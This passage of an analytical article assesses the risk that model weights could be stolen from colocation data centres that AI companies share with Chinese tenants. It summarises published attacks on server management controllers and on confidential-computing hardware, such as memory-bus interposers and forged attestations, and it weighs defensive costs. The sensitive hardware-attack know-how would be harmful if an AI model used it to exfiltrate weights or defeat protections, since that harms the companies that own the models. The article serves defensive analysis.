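Shah and Feldman argue that this everyday access makes it dangerous for American AI companies to share buildings with Chinese ones. They worry mainly about the theft of model weights, the parameters that training produces. Because space is scarce, companies from both countries end up in the same data centres, where short-term local contractors often do the maintenance. A tenant or technician with regular access could get past door cards, cameras and logs, then plant a spying device or substitute an altered part. They think this is much easier abroad, where American oversight is weaker.

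An American company is unlikely to train its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant, because such training takes tens of thousands of chips, which fill whole halls or buildings. The danger is more realistic where companies run finished models, since a complete copy of a model can fit in a single server, which could easily stand in a shared room. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for about 600 billion parameters at one byte each.

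A spy who rents the next cage can enter the room but has no key to anyone else's equipment, and still has to find out which cage holds the model. Shah and Feldman complain that landlords rarely disclose who their tenants are, but this secrecy also makes the target harder to find. A lease is mainly useful as cover, because it gives the spy a reason to be in the building at night with tools and crates, and regular contact with its technicians. A hostile government could get much of the same access by recruiting a technician in a building with no Chinese tenants.

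Some of their digital examples apply more to cloud services than to colocation. Flaws in virtualisation software, which divides one machine among several customers, can expose one customer's data to another, but colocation tenants normally have their own machines. They do share power and cooling, so an attack on those systems could stop a neighbour's servers.

The article's two figures on the size of the industry probably come from market researchers who were measuring different things. ABI Research's *How Many Data Centers Are There and Where Are They Being Built?* (2024) forecast 5,709 public data centres worldwide by the end of 2024, including 5,186 colocation sites:

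5,186 ÷ 5,709 ≈ 91%

This count gives a small city site the same weight as a giant campus. The figure of a fifth matches Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, which puts colocation at 20 percent of global capacity at the end of 2025, excluding space leased by hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies). Hyperscalers had 48 percent of global capacity and leased a little over 40 percent of that share, or roughly another fifth of the total. About two-fifths of the world's capacity is therefore in leased or colocation space, though a hyperscaler often takes a whole building. Neither figure shows how many sites have both American and Chinese tenants, or how many hold valuable models.

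Shah and Feldman cite no case of anyone stealing an AI model by tampering with a neighbour's server. Well-known leaks of model weights were easier to carry out. Meta's first LLaMA model spread online in March 2023, about a week after the company began offering it to researchers. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French AI company, leaked one of its models. These examples suggest that a thief would usually look for a careless insider first, though skilled physical thefts may have happened without becoming public.

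### The Wyoming order

Shah and Feldman open with the example of the Wyoming cryptocurrency mine that the US government closed in 2024. MineOne, a company majority owned by Chinese nationals, had bought the roughly 12-acre site in Cheyenne in June 2022. The site was within a mile of Warren Air Force Base, which has nuclear missiles. The US committee that reviews foreign investments learned of the purchase from a public tip.

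President Biden's order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (Federal Register, 2024), gave MineOne 90 days to remove its equipment and 120 days to sell the land. It made no finding that spying had occurred. The American company CleanSpark bought the site with the investment committee's approval, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base* (2024).

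The case is a weak precedent for shared data centres because MineOne owned its site and the order was about foreign-made equipment near a missile base, not access to another tenant's servers. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the mine was also near a Microsoft data centre that served the Pentagon. That is closer to Shah and Feldman's concern, but the order did not mention the data centre.

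### Flaws in the management controller

Many attacks don't require entering the building. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets an administrator remotely restart the machine or reinstall its software. It works even when the rest of the server is switched off. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* explains that a BMC operates outside the operating system's control and has full access to the machine. Security software on the server may therefore miss an intruder who has taken over the BMC.

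In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software made by AMI, that let attackers bypass the login remotely. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium lists Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers that use the software. In June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are exploiting. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA's alert did not identify the attackers or their victims.

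This is strong evidence of a danger to servers, but it only weakly supports the argument about neighbours. An attacker in Shenzhen can reach BMCs exposed to the internet as easily as one in the next cage can. Being nearby helps only if the tenant keeps its BMCs on a closed network and the attacker can physically connect to it.

The risk is greater when an operator or compute provider runs one management network for many customers, because an intruder who takes over one BMC may then be able to attack the others. Companies that rent whole servers to one customer after another face a further risk. Changes to a BMC's firmware can survive when the provider erases the drives, so a customer could inherit a compromised server from an earlier customer, even if the two never shared a building.

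### Attacks on confidential computing

Encryption protects data stored on a drive or sent over a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing is meant to protect data during that work. The processor runs the work in a trusted execution environment and encrypts the memory with keys that the server's owner doesn't have. It also produces an attestation, a signed proof that the protection is on and that the expected software is running. A customer can check the attestation before sending anything secret.

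Nvidia extends the protection to AI chips. In its Blackwell generation, the protection covers model weights, prompts and outputs as they move between processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But *CloakLM* (2026) notes that the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, protected only by access controls, because encrypting that memory would slow down every calculation. That memory is in the same package as the chip, so it is much harder to tap than the server's removable memory modules.

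In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on the processors that confidential computing relies on. Each used a small device placed inside the server.

| Attack | Researchers | Equipment cost | What they showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Under €50 | The device could extract protected data from Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Up to about $1,000 | An attacker could take the secret key behind attestations from an Intel server that still counted as fully trusted |
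| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik | Under $1,000 | Similar attacks worked on newer Intel and AMD servers, and the team could pass Nvidia's attestation with the protection off |

The Battering RAM cost comes from KU Leuven. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of the devices in the first two studies at $50 to $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap team's account of its result. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The drop in cost matters because cloud services had sometimes dismissed physical attacks as possible only in expensive laboratories.

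The attack on Nvidia's system undermined the proof that a machine is protected (its attestation) but did not read the GPU's memory. A customer could receive a valid attestation and then send its model to a machine with no protection. An attacker can use a stolen Intel key to forge attestations on other processors, so the compromised server and the one that receives the model can be in different buildings.

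Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires the attacker to control the server's operating system. This makes it hard for a technician acting alone and harder still for a neighbour, who would have to open someone else's server and break into its software. A dishonest compute provider already has both kinds of access. The attack therefore matters most to customers who hope to rely on confidential computing instead of trusting their provider.

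The chip makers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel had stated years earlier that its memory encryption offered only limited protection against people with physical access (Intel, 2025). Some newer Intel processors have a mode that adds protection against Battering RAM, but Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the third attack out of scope as well. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last, because Intel indicated that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors.

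According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the problem arose because manufacturers deliberately gave up resistance to physical attacks so they could protect large amounts of memory at high speed. Intel advises customers to find out how well a machine is physically protected. In a colocation data centre, customers must therefore trust the operator's locks and staff again, though confidential computing still protects against a remote administrator who can't touch the hardware.

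### China's intelligence law

Shah and Feldman say the Chinese tenant is bound by Beijing's intelligence laws. Article 7 of the main one, the National Intelligence Law of 2017, requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. In a letter about China Telecom, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) applied this duty to both state-owned and "purportedly private" companies.

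Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. An opinion that Huawei commissioned from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun in 2018 concluded that the law does not oblige companies to plant backdoors and does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. Article 8 also requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that such limits mean little when no independent court can protect a company that refuses. Both positions can be correct, because Clarke's concerns the state's power rather than the text of the law. His point seems more important to a foreign company assessing the risk, but it would apply even if China repealed the law.

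Legal pressure on a company can only give a government access that the company already has or can obtain. A Chinese tenant under orders from Beijing could hand over its own data but couldn't open its neighbour's cage. A spy would gain much more from pressure on an operator with master keys, a vendor with a remote connection or a carrier that handles other companies' traffic.

### Chinese carriers in American data centres

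China's state-owned telecoms carriers are a stronger example of the risk, because their business depends on connecting to other networks. Between 2019 and 2022, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) denied or revoked the authorisation of China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom to operate in the US on security grounds. Appeals courts upheld the decisions against China Telecom in 2022 and China Unicom in 2024, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD (2026)). An attempt to extend the restrictions to internet service failed in 2025, when another court blocked the FCC's net neutrality rules.

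The FCC had only stopped the carriers from selling certain services, so they could keep equipment in rented data-centre space. *Stranger Pings* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) found that the carriers remained "deeply embedded in the U.S. internet ecosystem". China Telecom disclosed ten active points of presence (sites where a carrier's equipment connects to other networks) in seven metropolitan areas. China Mobile's records listed 39 entries at 27 facilities. About a quarter of China Telecom's US transmission hardware still came from Huawei.

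There is good evidence that the equipment is there. ComplexDiscovery reports that it includes subpoenaed company records and eight sworn interviews, and that Beijing contests the findings. Evidence of misuse is thinner. The committee wrote that this presence could have helped the hackers behind Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telecoms companies, but did not find that it had. The committee was mostly concerned about network traffic. A carrier can observe or divert a tenant's traffic, though much of it is encrypted, and connecting to the tenant's network doesn't give the carrier the tenant's passwords.

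The interviews also showed that a user can be hidden behind an operator's parent company. A compliance officer at China Unicom's American subsidiary testified that the subsidiary served its parent's customers in China without asking their names.

The US government has moved slowly against the carriers' equipment. In April 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed further limits and considered banning other carriers from connecting to carriers on its security list. The ban could extend to the listed carriers' data centres, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026). On November 19 the FCC voted only to ban Chinese firms from direct access to American phone numbers (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026).

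Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, has introduced a bill to bar high-risk carriers from running data centres or offering cloud services in the United States. *Banned Chinese Telecoms Still Hold Data Center Footholds, Prompting $1M-A-Day Penalty Bill* (Scott, 2026) reports that the bill would penalise continuing violations at $1 million a day and could also penalise American business partners. Harrigan expects the bill to carry over to the next Congress.

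### A Chinese tenant's exposure

Chinese companies face similar risks when they use foreign data centres, and US export rules make those risks worse. Because a Chinese company needs a licence to own restricted chips in Malaysia, it usually rents servers that a foreign company administers. The foreign company may be able to copy the customer's training data, programs and finished model. In the hard-drive case, the engineers took their model's parameters home, but copies could have stayed on the servers in Malaysia unless the engineers erased the storage properly.

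Foreign governments can also demand access. Malaysian investigators could seize servers in Johor under local law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid order obtain data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if the data is stored abroad. If ByteDance uses Oracle's servers in Johor, as ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access assumes, an American court could order Oracle to hand over some of ByteDance's data.

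American surveillance law may also apply to data centre landlords. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies compel American service providers to help collect foreigners' communications. In 2024 Congress widened it to cover providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which could include a data centre operator that owns no servers. The authority was due to expire in April 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

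KU Leuven says a Battering RAM attack could come through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance of the kind Edward Snowden revealed. A Chinese company using a foreign data centre has reason to worry about both. Confidential computing could limit what its host sees, but the company would have to trust American chip makers for that protection.

### Defences and their costs

The cheapest defences are ordinary security practices. A tenant can encrypt its drives, use its own locks and cameras, and put seals on its servers. An intruder usually has to switch a server off to open it and reach its memory, so the tenant should investigate any unexplained shutdown before trusting the machine again. The tenant can also put BMCs on a closed network and install security updates promptly, though updating a BMC may require taking the server out of service.

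Escorting every contractor costs more. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness. The escort also needs enough technical knowledge to recognise work that isn't on the ticket.

Confidential computing appears to slow AI models only slightly. *Crypto x AI* reports a slowdown of less than 7 percent when running a small model with 8 billion parameters, and almost none for one with 70 billion. On the Johor cluster, a 7 percent slowdown would be like losing about 143 of the 2,048 chips. These figures are for running finished models, so they don't measure how much protecting a large training run would slow it.

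*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends confidential computing for weights and training code, along with tight limits on what can leave the protected area. Limits on outgoing data work well for models because the weights are so large. At a cap of 10 megabits per second, a 600-gigabyte model would take more than five days to leave:

600 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 10 megabits per second = 480,000 seconds ≈ 5.6 days

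A chatbot's text answers would fit easily within this limit on data transfers, but a developer that moves large datasets in and out would find it impractical. The limit also would not stop someone from carrying the data out of the building.

Some services now counter forged attestations by accepting only processors that they know are in secure locations, according to Chuang and colleagues. This limits the choice of host, and the customer still has to trust whoever vouches for the location.

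A tenant can avoid close neighbours by renting a whole hall. Suppose an American company needs one megawatt, but the hall has three. At the assumed rent of $120 per kilowatt a month, keeping the other two megawatts empty would cost:

2,000 kilowatts × $120 × 12 months = $2.88 million a year

One megawatt can power about 100 eight-chip servers, which would cost roughly $30 million at $300,000 each. A company with a valuable model might accept the extra rent, but a start-up probably couldn't afford it. The private hall wouldn't protect against access by technicians or vendors, or against flaws in the BMCs.

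Shah and Feldman want regulators to set standards for sensitive data centres, covering entry, staff screening and incoming hardware. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required companies to keep certain model weights on separate servers from other companies' data. American standards could help in the United States, but a tenant in Johor would have to negotiate similar terms.

They also advise AI companies to find out who their neighbours are, but an operator may have promised other tenants confidentiality. Even a full tenant list could omit subtenants and remote users, such as the Dutch company and the Shenzhen firm in the original Johor example.
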